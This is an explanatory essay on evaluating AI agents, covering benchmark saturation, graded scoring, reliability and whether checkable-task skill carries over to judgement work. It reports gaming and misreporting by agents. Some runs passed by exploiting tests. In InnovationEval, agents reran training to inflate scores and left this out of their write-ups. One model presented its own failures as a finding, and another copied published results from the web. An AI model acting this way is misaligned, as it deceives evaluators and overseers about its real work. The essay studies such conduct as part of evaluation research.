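Epoch AI has built a benchmark on this principle, called FrontierMath: Open Problems. It consists of unsolved problems that mathematicians care about, and the person who contributes each problem also writes a program to check solutions. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, says the main difficulty is thinking of suitable problems, because few unsolved questions are both interesting and checkable by a program.

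The highest possible score on a benchmark of unsolved problems is unknown. Unlike a task with a reference solution, an unsolved problem may have no solution that the checking program accepts. If every model fails, nobody can tell whether the models are too weak or the problem is impossible. A problem also stops being useful once its solution is public.

When the task is to rebuild a program, checking is still easy but less conclusive. The original program supplies the right output for any input, even if the benchmark's builders couldn't have written that program themselves, but no finite set of tests can show that two programs always agree. The approach also works only for software that already exists.

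Much other work has no easy check at all:

- A security review may conclude that a program has no serious flaws. One successful attack would refute this, but failing to find an attack doesn't prove it.
- Only time can show whether a business plan or a long-range forecast was good.
- The quality of a legal strategy or a design depends on judgement, so a grader who knows less than the agent may not recognize the better one.

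For work like this, Esposito and Zhang's argument still holds.

### Can benchmark designers keep up?

On the same podcast, Burnham said "we're living through a golden age of benchmarking", because capable models give benchmarks more to measure. He argued that if someone spends half a day trying to get an AI system to do a task they want done and fails, that task can be made into a benchmark.

He also thinks a benchmark can be useful even if models saturate it on the day of its release, because the result replaces a vague impression of progress with a definite finding. That's true, but a saturated benchmark doesn't help compare later models.

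Burnham cites GPQA, a set of difficult science questions from late 2023. He says it was still unsaturated when models that reason at length before answering arrived, and became saturated only in the winter of 2025. It was expensive to make because experts in several fields had to test one another's questions. He suggests that spending on benchmarks could grow along with AI companies' revenue. To avoid working for months on a test that is already too easy, he would release a few sample tasks early and see whether models can do them.

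Adamczewski is more cautious. He guesses that AI tools roughly double his speed at building benchmarks, and says that MirrorCode, where he was the main experienced engineer, would have gone much faster with three engineers. But he was reluctant to predict how long the benchmark would last. Before its release, his best guess was that models with a larger budget could already complete every program of up to about 100,000 lines.

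METR staff say that money alone won't solve the shortage of long tasks. They spent several researcher-years collecting human completion times for their earlier tasks and still didn't finish. They expect tasks to become exponentially harder to build and time as they get longer. They also expect longer tasks to be less realistic, because most jobs that take a person more than 16 hours aren't self-contained. An engineer on a two-week project asks colleagues questions and changes the plan, and a benchmark has to leave most of that out. MirrorCode was meant to help with the shortage, but METR staff found it less representative of their existing suite than they had hoped.

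METR is therefore looking for measures that don't depend on timing people. One option is to train AI judges to estimate how long a task would take a human, and another is to use records of real work.

Burnham is probably right that designers can keep finding checkable tasks that agents fail, at least in software and mathematics. METR's problem is harder because it also wants to know what success on those tasks means in human terms. MirrorCode's designers made the tasks longer without timing anyone, so the estimate for gotree is vague, ranging from two to 17 weeks. The upper end is 8.5 times the lower, or about three doublings, which is equivalent to 11 months of AI progress at the recent doubling time of about 110 days.

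## Would finer scoring do more than harder tasks?

Once the best agents score about the same on a benchmark, its builders usually release a harder version, and AI developers drop the old one from their reports. This makes progress hard to follow. Dong and colleagues, who sorted three leaderboards into tiers, also reviewed 57 reports that seven AI companies published with their flagship models. Readers could compare only about a third of the agent results in each report with those for the company's previous flagship. For the rest, the benchmark, its version, the choice of tasks or the scaffold had changed.

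Dong and colleagues argue that many saturated benchmarks need better scoring more than harder tasks, because pass-or-fail scoring discards much of the information in a run. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that even after every good agent passes nearly every task, a benchmark can still measure what agents cost, how reliable they are and how much their performance depends on the scaffold.

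### Keeping the number behind the verdict

One Terminal-Bench 2.0 task gives the agent a slow database query to speed up. The test times the agent's query and passes it if the time is below a threshold. It then discards the measurement, so a query that barely meets the threshold gets the same score as one ten times faster.

Dong and colleagues propose keeping the measurement. Their score needs two fixed points for each task: a baseline $J_{base}$, such as the speed of the original program, and a reference $J_{ref}$, such as the speed an expert achieved. If the agent achieves $J$, its score is

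$$s = \min\left(3,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\log(J/J_{base})}{\log(J_{ref}/J_{base})}\right)\right)$$

The baseline scores 0, the reference scores 1, and nothing scores above 3. A validity check comes first, so a fast program that gives wrong answers gets zero.

Suppose an expert made a program twice as fast, and the pass mark is the expert's result.

| Agent's speedup | Pass or fail | Graded score |
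| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | fail | 0.58 |
| 2 | pass | 1 |
| 2.5 | pass | 1.3 |
| 8 | pass | 3 |
| 10 | pass | 3 (3.3 without the cap) |

The logarithm follows from two requirements. The score shouldn't depend on the unit of measurement, so it can use only the ratio $J/J_{base}$. The scores for successive improvements should also add up, so that doubling a program's speed and then tripling it earns the same total as a sixfold speedup. The only continuous functions that meet both requirements are multiples of the logarithm.

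The logarithm also keeps a few tasks from dominating the average. On ALE-Bench, a set of optimization problems from programming contests, Dong and colleagues tried a score proportional to the raw improvement, and 5% of the tasks accounted for 79% of the total. With the logarithm, the share was 11%.

The cap keeps weak references from inflating scores. Without it, an agent that doubled a program's speed would score 693 if the expert had made that program only 0.1% faster.

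### The same runs, graded and ungraded

ALE-Bench has 40 problems with no single right answer, so contestants look for the best solution they can find. Its official score, which is based on contest performance, separates the top ten models into three tiers. Dong and colleagues rescored the same runs as pass or fail, counting a pass whenever a model at least matched the median human contestant. Under this scoring, five models passed 39 of the 40 problems, and the top ten fell into a single tier.

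Nearly half of all runs beat the median human, so the useful differences were above the pass mark. Giving partial credit up to that mark but none beyond it still produced only one tier. The third tier is uncertain because there were only 40 problems. When Dong and colleagues resampled the problems, the graded score produced at least two tiers 99.6% of the time, while pass/fail scoring always produced one.

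This shows that a pass mark can hide real differences. But ALE-Bench's official score was already graded, so the experiment itself created the saturation that finer scoring then removed. Benchmarks that officially use pass/fail are a better test of the proposal, and finer scoring improved neither of the two in this comparison.

| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Tiers with official score | Tiers with pass/fail | Tiers with partial credit up to the reference | Tiers with graded score |
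| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALE-Bench | 47.8% | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune (speeding up numerical programs) | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency (speeding up real codebases) | 36.3% | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| METR's tasks | 3.7% | pass/fail | 3 | 3 | not available |
| MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) | 10.8% | pass/fail | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Few runs on METR's tasks beat the reference, so finer scoring had little extra performance to credit. METR's released scores are also capped at the reference, which prevented a full test. On MLE-bench, pass/fail scoring already separated the top models well, and the graded score separated them less well because a few extreme results added noise.

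SWE-fficiency shows that a graded score can be worse than pass/fail at telling models apart if it is averaged poorly. Its official score is a harmonic mean, in which failed tasks outweigh almost everything else. That score couldn't separate any of the seven models, while counting passes sorted them into four tiers.

### Why not raise the pass mark?

A contest result can be compared with any pass mark, so Dong and colleagues could also try the usual remedy of making the test stricter. They split 141 models into 46 released by the end of 2025 and 95 released later, although they had to reconstruct many of the later release dates.

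| Scoring rule | Tiers among the earlier top ten | Tiers among the later top ten | Earlier models with zero on every problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match the median human | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| Match the contest winner | 1 | 2 | 89% |
| Pass mark tuned to the earlier models | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Six pass marks per problem | 2 | 3 | 0% |
| Graded score, capped at 3 | 2 | 3 | 0% |

Requiring models to match the contest winner separates the newest ones, but 89% of the earlier models then score zero on everything. A lower pass mark that separates the earlier models leaves the later ones tied. A single pass mark can rank models only within a limited range of ability, and raising it shifts that range without widening it. Using several marks per problem widens the range, and a continuous score is the limit of adding more marks.

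The higher mark would be nearly good enough for someone choosing between this year's models, since it separated models into two tiers, compared with three for the graded score. The graded score is more useful for following progress over several years because it puts old and new models on one scale.

The experiment also raised the pass mark on the same 40 problems. A real successor, such as Terminal-Bench 3.0, has new tasks, which Dong and colleagues acknowledge they didn't simulate. Their result is therefore an argument against marking old tasks more strictly, but it doesn't show that graded scores work better than new tasks.

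### Most tasks have no number to keep

Dong and colleagues read the tests for all 89 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks and found only 18 tasks whose tests compare a measured quantity with a threshold. They found none in samples of 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 30 from OSWorld-Verified and 20 from τ²-bench, although samples this small could miss such tasks even if they made up 10% to 15% of a benchmark. Some tasks have no obvious room for finer scoring. For example, an agent either rebooks the right flight or doesn't, and there is no obvious way to do it much better than the reference.

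They reran 13 of the 18 tasks with four models and three attempts each, changing the tests only to print the measurement. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on pass/fail. On a task to speed up a portfolio calculation, all their runs passed, but Opus 5 had a median speedup of 10.9, compared with 1.3 for the other two. On a task to recover a neural network, the median error ranged from 0.016 to 0.60.

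These large differences on single tasks improved the overall ranking only slightly. The measurements separated four of the six pairs of models, while pass/fail separated three. The extra pair was tied again when the analysis included only passing runs. With 39 attempts per model, this is weak evidence either way.

The measurements did help expose two GPT-5.3-Codex runs that had passed by exploiting the test. Printing a number took only one or two lines of code per task, so benchmark builders should probably do it wherever they can, even if they keep the pass mark.

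A graded score also gives agents more to gain from exploiting a flawed measurement. An agent that fakes an enormous speedup earns one point under pass/fail but three under this formula, so the validity check has to be stronger.

Partial credit below the pass mark can also help distinguish models that rarely pass. On *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, a very hard programming benchmark, four models earned full marks on only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs, so pass/fail scoring would barely separate them. With partial credit they scored 32.2% to 40.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly ahead of the other three. The experts who wrote the tasks can keep unusable work from scoring well by marking some criteria as essential. Missing one caps the score, for example at 0.60, and breaking certain rules reduces it to zero.

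Giving partial credit to attempts below the pass mark therefore makes a benchmark more useful when it is new and agents fail most of its tasks. Once agents pass most of them, it helps to give higher scores to attempts that exceed the mark.

### What strong agents revealed about CORE-Bench

Nadgir and colleagues studied CORE-Bench, a benchmark that agents had already solved. An agent gets the code and data from a published scientific paper, has to make the code run, and answers questions about the results. The hardest version, CORE-Bench Hard, has 45 tasks from computer science, medicine and the social sciences. *CORE-Bench* (2024) reported that GPT-4o scored 22% on this version.

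In December 2025, Sayash Kapoor, one of CORE-Bench's creators, declared the benchmark solved in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% with the benchmark's own scaffold, CORE-Agent, and 78% with a Claude Code scaffold that the researcher Nicholas Carlini submitted. Correcting grading errors raised the latter score to 95%.

Nadgir and colleagues then searched the logs of strong agents for more faults in the tasks. They used a language model to flag suspicious runs and checked those runs by hand. They found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20. Four tasks had both, so 31 of the 45 were faulty.

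One question asked for the label of the blue line in a plot. An agent could work this out from the plotting software's default colour order, without reproducing anything. A question in another task asked for the highest value on an axis, but the answer key had the lowest.

Weaker agents hadn't exposed these faults because they often got stuck installing software. They rarely got far enough to find a shortcut or give a correct answer that the grader would reject. This is a good reason to keep examining a benchmark after agents solve it, particularly if researchers want to reuse its design or rely on its old scores.

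The team removed 16 tasks, repaired 15 and added 10 new ones to make CORE-Bench v1.1, which has 39 tasks. This version was saturated too, as Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task and five other setups each missed only one. The faults had distorted the original scores, but agents had also become good at this kind of work.

To test whether the ability carried over to other fields, the team built CORE-Bench OOD ("out of distribution"), which has 19 tasks, mostly from engineering and physics. Twelve setups scored between 84% and 100%, which suggests that the ability does carry over.

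Nadgir and colleagues also report that the top five setups were statistically tied on the new fields. This means little, because they used the square-root adjustment from Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index, which treats 19 tasks as about 4 and so widened the margin for a tie to 29 points. The high scores are better evidence, but only about a change of field, because the agents were still doing the same kind of job.

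### How much depends on the scaffold

No scaffold was best for every model on CORE-Bench v1.1. GPT-5.4 at medium effort passed 94.9% of the tasks in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and 51.3% in CORE-Agent. Opus 4.6 scored higher in CORE-Agent (100%) than in Claude Code (92.3%).

Different time limits complicate the comparison. CORE-Agent had five hours per task, while the other scaffolds had 45 minutes. Five of the seven failures in Claude Code were timeouts, and in one of those Opus 4.6 had already calculated the right answer. But extra time can't explain GPT-5.4's result, because it did far worse in CORE-Agent.

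Equal scores can come from different abilities. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with both the CORE-Agent and OpenCode scaffolds, but its results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Part of the variation between scaffolds seems to come from how agents handle broken code. Runs passed 95% of the time when the agent fixed the specific fault and 68% when it rewrote the program. The pattern was similar on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both approaches.

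Liu and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified varied by 29.8 points across nine scaffolds, more than three times the spread of scores among the top thirty. Anyone using a leaderboard to choose a model should therefore test it in the software they plan to use.

### Cost as a separate measure

Two agents with the same pass rate can differ greatly in cost. On CORE-Bench v1.1, GPT-5.3-Codex at medium effort and GPT-5.4 at high effort both passed 38 of 39 tasks, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less.

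Dong and colleagues found larger differences among the tied top-ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Among the six with token records, median token use per run varied by a factor of 7.3. Among the four whose runs they could price, the median cost per run ranged from $0.44 to $2.47. The cheapest agent per run used the model with the highest price per token, so token prices alone are a poor guide to the cost of a run.

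Cost per run can also be misleading when agents have different pass rates. An agent that costs $1 per run and succeeds half the time costs $2 per success, more than an agent that costs $1.50 per run and always succeeds. Even cost per success leaves out the expense of finding the failures, which benchmarks rarely include.

Dong and colleagues combined quality and cost into a single score on ALE-Bench and found that the ranking depended heavily on the weight given to cost. As the weight rose from 0.5 to 2, 129 of 137 neighbouring pairs swapped places. Among the later models, the combined score also tended to rank those with better contest results lower. They recommend reporting cost beside quality, with the date of the prices, and leaving the trade-off to the buyer.

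### Success on every attempt

Evaluators can also compare agents on pass^k, Yao and colleagues' measure of success in all of $k$ attempts. If each attempt has an independent 90% chance of success, the chance of eight successes in a row is

$$0.9^8 \approx 0.43$$

In practice, evaluators run each task $n$ times, count the successes $c$, and calculate the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes:

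$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

An agent that succeeds in four of five runs has a pass^2 of $6/10$, or 60%.

The 43% figure assumes that the agent has the same 90% chance of passing every task. An agent that always passes the same nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth has a pass^8 of 90%. Its owner can learn which tasks not to give it, which isn't possible when failures are random.

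In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this difference with a consistency score, the average of $(2p-1)^2$ over tasks, where $p$ is the success rate on one task. The agent with predictable failures scores 1, while an agent with a 90% chance of success on every task scores 0.64.

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task from GAIA and a corrected part of τ-bench. They also tested the agents with reworded instructions and simulated faults, and asked them to rate their confidence. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, although accuracy rose considerably. They conclude that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be useful as an assistant, because a person checks its work, but unacceptable when it works alone.

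Accuracy limits how much reliability scores can change the rankings, though. An agent that passes 93% of its runs can't have a consistency score below 0.74, however its failures are distributed, while one that passes 60% can score as low as 0.04. This is partly why Nadgir and colleagues' most accurate agent was also their most consistent.

Across repeated runs of five agents on CORE-Bench v1.1, the pass rate averaged 93%, but the agents' stated confidence averaged 32.1%. Their confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing successes from failures, so someone using these agents couldn't save time by checking only the low-confidence answers. Confidence fell as more of the agents' commands failed, although failed commands didn't predict a failed task.

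### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses a very strict version of pass^k on questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with four versions of the same problem. A model gets a family right only if it answers each version correctly on all four attempts, for 16 correct answers in total.

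The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 85.8% on the strict measure. Most of the drop came from requiring correct answers to all four versions of a question. When the models only had to answer the same question correctly four times, they still scored 93.8% to 97.5%.

A model that fails one version of a question is only slightly more likely to fail the others, so each family behaves almost like four unrelated questions. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 93.8% of individual questions correctly in all four attempts. If the questions in a family were unrelated, its family score would be $0.938^4$, or 77%, and its actual score was 80.5%. Kelly and colleagues take this as evidence that the models usually have the ability but apply it inconsistently, since a model without the ability should fail the whole family. That seems right, but it also means that much of the fall to 86%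 comes from small error rates compounding across the four versions.

The strict measure spreads the models out. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the strict measure. But the margins of error also grew about threefold, so the gap was only about one and a half times as large relative to the noise. The intervals for GPT-6.2 Astra (92.4%) and GPT-6.2 Sol (86.9%) still overlap.

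The results are also hard to apply to agents. The exam consists of single questions without tools, about three quarters of the wrong answers were mistakes in reading images, and the builders kept only questions that at least one model had failed. They also didn't give people the strict test, which requires right answers to all four versions of a question. Human testers got 90.8% of the original questions right on one attempt. If their errors were independent, they would get all four versions right 68% of the time.

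### People working with agents

Nadgir and colleagues ran a small randomised study of how much agents help people, which a benchmark of agents working alone can't measure. Five of the paper's own authors tried to reproduce results from 20 published papers in machine learning and social science. Each worked on ten papers, five by hand and five with GPT-5.4 in Codex, for up to three hours per session.

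Manual sessions lasted 2.11 times as long as agent sessions. The true difference is probably larger, because five of the 25 manual sessions reached the time limit and none of the agent sessions did.

In 19 of the 25 agent sessions, the agent did everything after the initial setup. The study therefore mostly compares an agent's speed with a person's, and it may understate how much human attention the agent saved. It doesn't show whether the agent's work was more accurate, because the team had no independently verified answers. The participants also knew when they were using the agent and had a stake in the findings.

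The study supports measuring something other than accuracy once agents reach the ceiling. It doesn't justify keeping the old CORE-Bench tasks, because it used 20 new papers instead.

### The case for new tasks

Cost, consistency and speed can help a buyer choose between agents that all do a job well, but they don't show whether any of those agents can do a harder one. CORE-Bench's tasks come from papers whose code runs in under 45 minutes, and its questions cover only selected results. An agent that passes every task cheaply and consistently might still fail on a project that needs weeks of computing or has missing data, and the only way to find out is to give it such a project.

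Finer scoring also can't stop agents from remembering or copying answers. The agents in the CORE-Bench study had full web access. In one run, GPT-5.4 couldn't find the paper's data, so it searched online for the published results and submitted a figure from the wrong experiment. It failed, but would have passed with a better search. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* reduced this risk by commissioning new work. Its solutions are unpublished, 82 of its 100 tasks start from code dated August or September 2026, and 76 of the 100 are private.

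The new tasks also left future models plenty of room to improve. On 80 of them, none of the seven models earned full marks on all five attempts, partly because the builders selected tasks that current models found difficult. Ordinary bug fixes and database changes have no speed or error to measure, so new tasks are usually the only way to create that room.

When a task produces a number, grading it takes less work than replacing the benchmark and is worth trying first. Builders can also use graded scores to connect old tasks to new ones. Dong and colleagues divided ALE-Bench into an older half and a harder, newer half, then reran three reference agents to put both halves on the same scale. The accuracy was within 1 to 3 points of what they would have achieved by rerunning every old model.

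## Does success on checkable tasks carry over to work that needs judgement?

Harder tasks and finer scores still measure only work that somebody can check, and AI developers train their models on the same kind of work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. This takes so many scores that the grader usually has to be a program. The method has worked well for coding and mathematics. As Newsroom America notes, it doesn't work as easily when nobody can say exactly what success is, or when the results take a long time to appear, as with a decision about what to research next.

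Tests that resemble a model's training may overstate what it can do on other tasks. Suppose that among older models, the ones that fixed the most bugs also planned the best experiments, because both skills depended on general ability. A bug-fixing benchmark would then have been a fair guide to planning ability. But if a developer trains its next model heavily on bug fixes, the model's score can rise without any improvement in its planning, which would make the benchmark a less reliable guide.

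The worry that success on checkable tasks doesn't carry over to work that needs judgement can mean that agents are worse at such work, that they are improving at it more slowly, or that the best model on benchmarks isn't the best at it. Forecasters should care most about the speed of improvement, because a constant lag would only make their predicted dates later. Someone choosing a model mostly needs to know whether models rank in the same order on both kinds of work.

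The opposing view is that success on checkable tasks does carry over to work that needs judgement. To finish a long programming task, an agent has to plan, notice its own mistakes and decide what to try next, and those skills are useful in almost any job. On this view, agents' judgement will improve as their coding does, though perhaps later.

Progress on benchmarks can't show whether success carries over to work that needs judgement. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress on harder-to-verify work may not have sped up as much. It found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems that models solve without external tools. Developers haven't focused their recent training on that setup, which may explain the difference, but there was too little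 early data to be confident. If that explanation is right, progress can be uneven even among checkable tasks.

### How agents do when people judge the work

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues at METR includes tasks that need judgement and are relevant to automating AI research. In one, a model designs a new evaluation for AI systems and METR's researchers score the design. In another, the model scores philosophical arguments.

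METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report by MIT Technology Review. But Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Both can be true if the bar is lower than the standard for a design METR would actually use. METR's staff are well placed to judge because designing evaluations is their job, but they share one organization's priorities, and another group might have found some of the designs useful.

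Models did worse than people at judging the philosophical arguments. These arguments have no answer key, so the ground truth presumably comes from people's assessments. A model that disagreed with them for a good reason would lose marks, and Esposito and Zhang's argument about models that surpass their graders would then apply. But for now, it seems more likely that the models are worse than people at judging arguments.

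METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a similar pattern in agents that AI companies were using internally in the spring. When progress was easy to verify, as in rebuilding a program or finding security holes, agents finished software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They did much worse at challenges that required strategic judgement, stealth or the ability to model an adversary. The evidence included eight open-ended challenges, among them hacking METR's own infrastructure and working out how to mimic sunlight.

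In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The grading rubric lists what Epoch would expect from an employee, so a score of 100% means Epoch would be happy to automate the task. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. GPT-6 Astra set the token budget too low in a pilot experiment, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to follow, but it crammed too much information into its chart, while an Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one.

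A model that scores 65% isn't necessarily 65% of the way to doing the job. Hong and colleagues point out that models may be meeting the easier items, such as suggesting a promising research direction, and missing harder ones, such as turning that direction into an experiment somebody could run. Epoch would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported results for six recent models. Again, none met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

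Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though they roughly tie at the top of Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. This is the best evidence here that benchmark rankings can mislead a buyer, but it comes from very few tasks. If the November round also had 11 tasks, and the gap between the two models typically varied by 20 points from task to task, the standard error would be $20/\sqrt{11}$, or about 6 points, and luck would be unlikely to explain a 17-point gap. If the gap varied by 35 points, the standard error would be nearly 11, and luck could reasonably explain the result.

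No model met the standard on any task, but this is partly because of how Epoch selects tasks. It removes tasks that models can do, so models will keep failing the ones that remain. For example, Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began producing an acceptable chart in one try most of the time, and it now partly automates that step.

### Is checkability what makes the difference?

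Designing a graphic differs from fixing a bug in many ways, so a gap in AI performance between them doesn't show that checkability is the cause. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original suite. But Newsroom America describes METR's tasks as both easier and more verifiable, and either difference could explain the result. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that METR has listed five systematic differences between its tasks and real ones, and automatic scoring is only one of them.

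*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* looks for features of METR's tasks that might explain why agents do better on some than on others. It finds little support for the explanations it tests, and its author attributes this mostly to problems with the method and the data. METR scored all the tasks in that suite automatically, so comparing them couldn't reveal much about the effect of automatic scoring anyway.

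A better test would have a result that is easy to measure but takes judgement to reach. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that comes close, InnovationEval, which asks an agent to invent a technique for improving a language model after its initial training. The agent's technique is compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The two models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, hadn't seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

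Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gains, but it made training much slower. After adjusting for the extra time and leaving out improvements that came from violating the spirit of the task, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to.

A measurable goal evidently wasn't enough. Each experiment in this kind of research takes a lot of computing time, so an agent has to judge which ideas are worth testing. But newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training still didn't match its results, and neither did Fable 5 when Owen and Bye gave it the text. Some of the shortfall must therefore come from poor execution as well as poor ideas, and execution is closer to the engineering that benchmarks already test.

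Both agents also inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher number, and their records show that they knew the reruns would have this effect. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. A program that recorded only the best number would have counted this noise as progress, so the task needed human review even though its main result was a number.

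Agents have done far better at Slay the Spire, a strategy video game. In six months, the best models went from struggling to beat it to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty, according to Epoch AI. A player makes many choices with no obviously right answer, but a run soon ends in a win or a loss, and it's easy to start another. Quick, easy feedback may matter more than whether a program can mark the final result. Two examples can't establish that, especially since developers may have trained their models on similar games.

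### Is judgement catching up?

A strict standard can hide progress. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* argues that if every generation of models produces research ideas that aren't quite good enough to use, people may feel that nothing is changing even as the ideas improve. The previous section described the same problem with high pass marks, but here the pass mark is the user's own judgement of what is good enough.

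METR's results on evaluation design fit that description. None of the designs counted as useful, but the ratings rose within a year from clearly below the bar to borderline above it. On Epoch's test, the average score of Anthropic's Fable models rose from 65% to 82% between the October and November rounds, while their score on the Capabilities Index rose from 166 to 174. OpenAI's Astra models scored 65% in both rounds. If the two rounds are comparable, judgement can improve quickly along with benchmark scores, but a new model doesn't always improve it.

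Models may already have some of the missing ability. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that simple fine-tuning, a modest amount of extra training, made a model better at evaluating arguments in areas such as philosophy and AI safety strategy. Most of the gain came from recognizing weak critiques, many of them written by models. The improvement survived when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the model hadn't just learned to recognize a style. If judges like this become reliable, developers could use them as graders in reinforcement learning to train models on work that no program can check today. But a judge that is good mainly at rejecting bad arguments would help much less in choosing between two good ones.

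Users also report expert-level work outside coding. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked Fable 5.2 for the most impressive thing he could share with his readers, and it made a video that he thought showed creativity and judgement at about the level of a human expert. He also found important areas where the model was well behind people. This is one person's view of a few examples, but it is some evidence that judgement has improved.

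The most pessimistic evidence comes from AI companies' internal data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared data from OpenAI and Google with METR-style time horizons estimated from benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at the recent doubling time of roughly 110 days, real work would be about a year and a half behind the benchmarks. A stable gap would only mean a delay, but Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark-based estimates would predict.

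The comparison has two weaknesses. The benchmark figures are extrapolations in a range where METR's direct measurements have been unreliable, so some of the factor of 33 may be error. Employees may also hand over harder and vaguer tasks as they come to trust the models, which would slow the growth of the internal horizon even if the models were improving quickly. These two problems seem unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

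METR (2026) limited its claim about Claude Mythos 5.2's progress to checkable work, calling the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks". It thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain. Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz, a contributor to the November update, expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish.

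Agents seem to be worse at work that needs judgement than at checkable tasks, though some are improving at it. It is much less clear whether they are improving more slowly at this work than on benchmarks, because nobody has a long series of comparable scores for it.

### How people grade professional work

The obvious way to get such scores is to have people grade the work. GDPval, which OpenAI released in 2025, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based its tasks on their own work. Each task comes with any files it needs and an expert's finished work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan.

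A grader from the same occupation compares the model's deliverable with the expert's, without being told which is which, and decides whether one is better or they are equally good. The main score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. In the original results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied just under half. Models have improved a lot since, so that figure is only a starting point.

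The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released in October 2025, uses freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Freelancers supplied the client's brief, the input files and the work they had delivered. The projects took them about 29 hours on average. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least as good as the freelancer's, and the main score is the share of projects where most of them say yes. The best agent at launch succeeded on fewer than 3% of projects, but that result is over a year old and isn't a reliable guide to current agents.

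| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Epoch AI's test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of tasks | Experienced professionals | Completed freelance projects | Epoch's own work |
| Number of tasks | 1,320, of which 220 are public | 240 | 11 in October 2026 |
| Standard of comparison | An expert's deliverable, seen blind | The freelancer's deliverable | A rubric for employees |
| Score | Share of comparisons won or tied | Share of projects a client would accept | Share of rubric items met |

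In a pairwise comparison like GDPval's, nobody has to write down every requirement in advance, so graders can reward a good decision that nobody anticipated. But the comparison only shows how the model did relative to one particular person, and a tie isn't much of an achievement if that person's work was mediocre. Epoch's rubric shows what is missing from the result, but someone has to decide beforehand what matters.

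Graders also disagree. On GDPval, two experts agreed about 71% of the time. To see roughly what this does to a score, suppose that each comparison has a right answer, that it is a simple win or loss, and that every grader independently gets it right with probability $q$. Two graders then agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.71$$

which gives a $q$ of about 0.82. Each grader is wrong 18% of the time, so by the formula for grading errors in an earlier section, a true gap of 10 points between two models would look like a gap of about 6.5. With three graders and a majority vote, it would look like 8.4. Not all of the disagreement is error, of course, because two clients can reasonably want different things.

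The Remote Labor Index reported much higher agreement between graders, about 94%, but graders would agree on most projects by chance when agents fail nearly all of them. Two graders who each accepted a random 3% of the projects would agree on about 94% of them. A more useful figure would be how often graders agree on the projects that at least one of them accepted.

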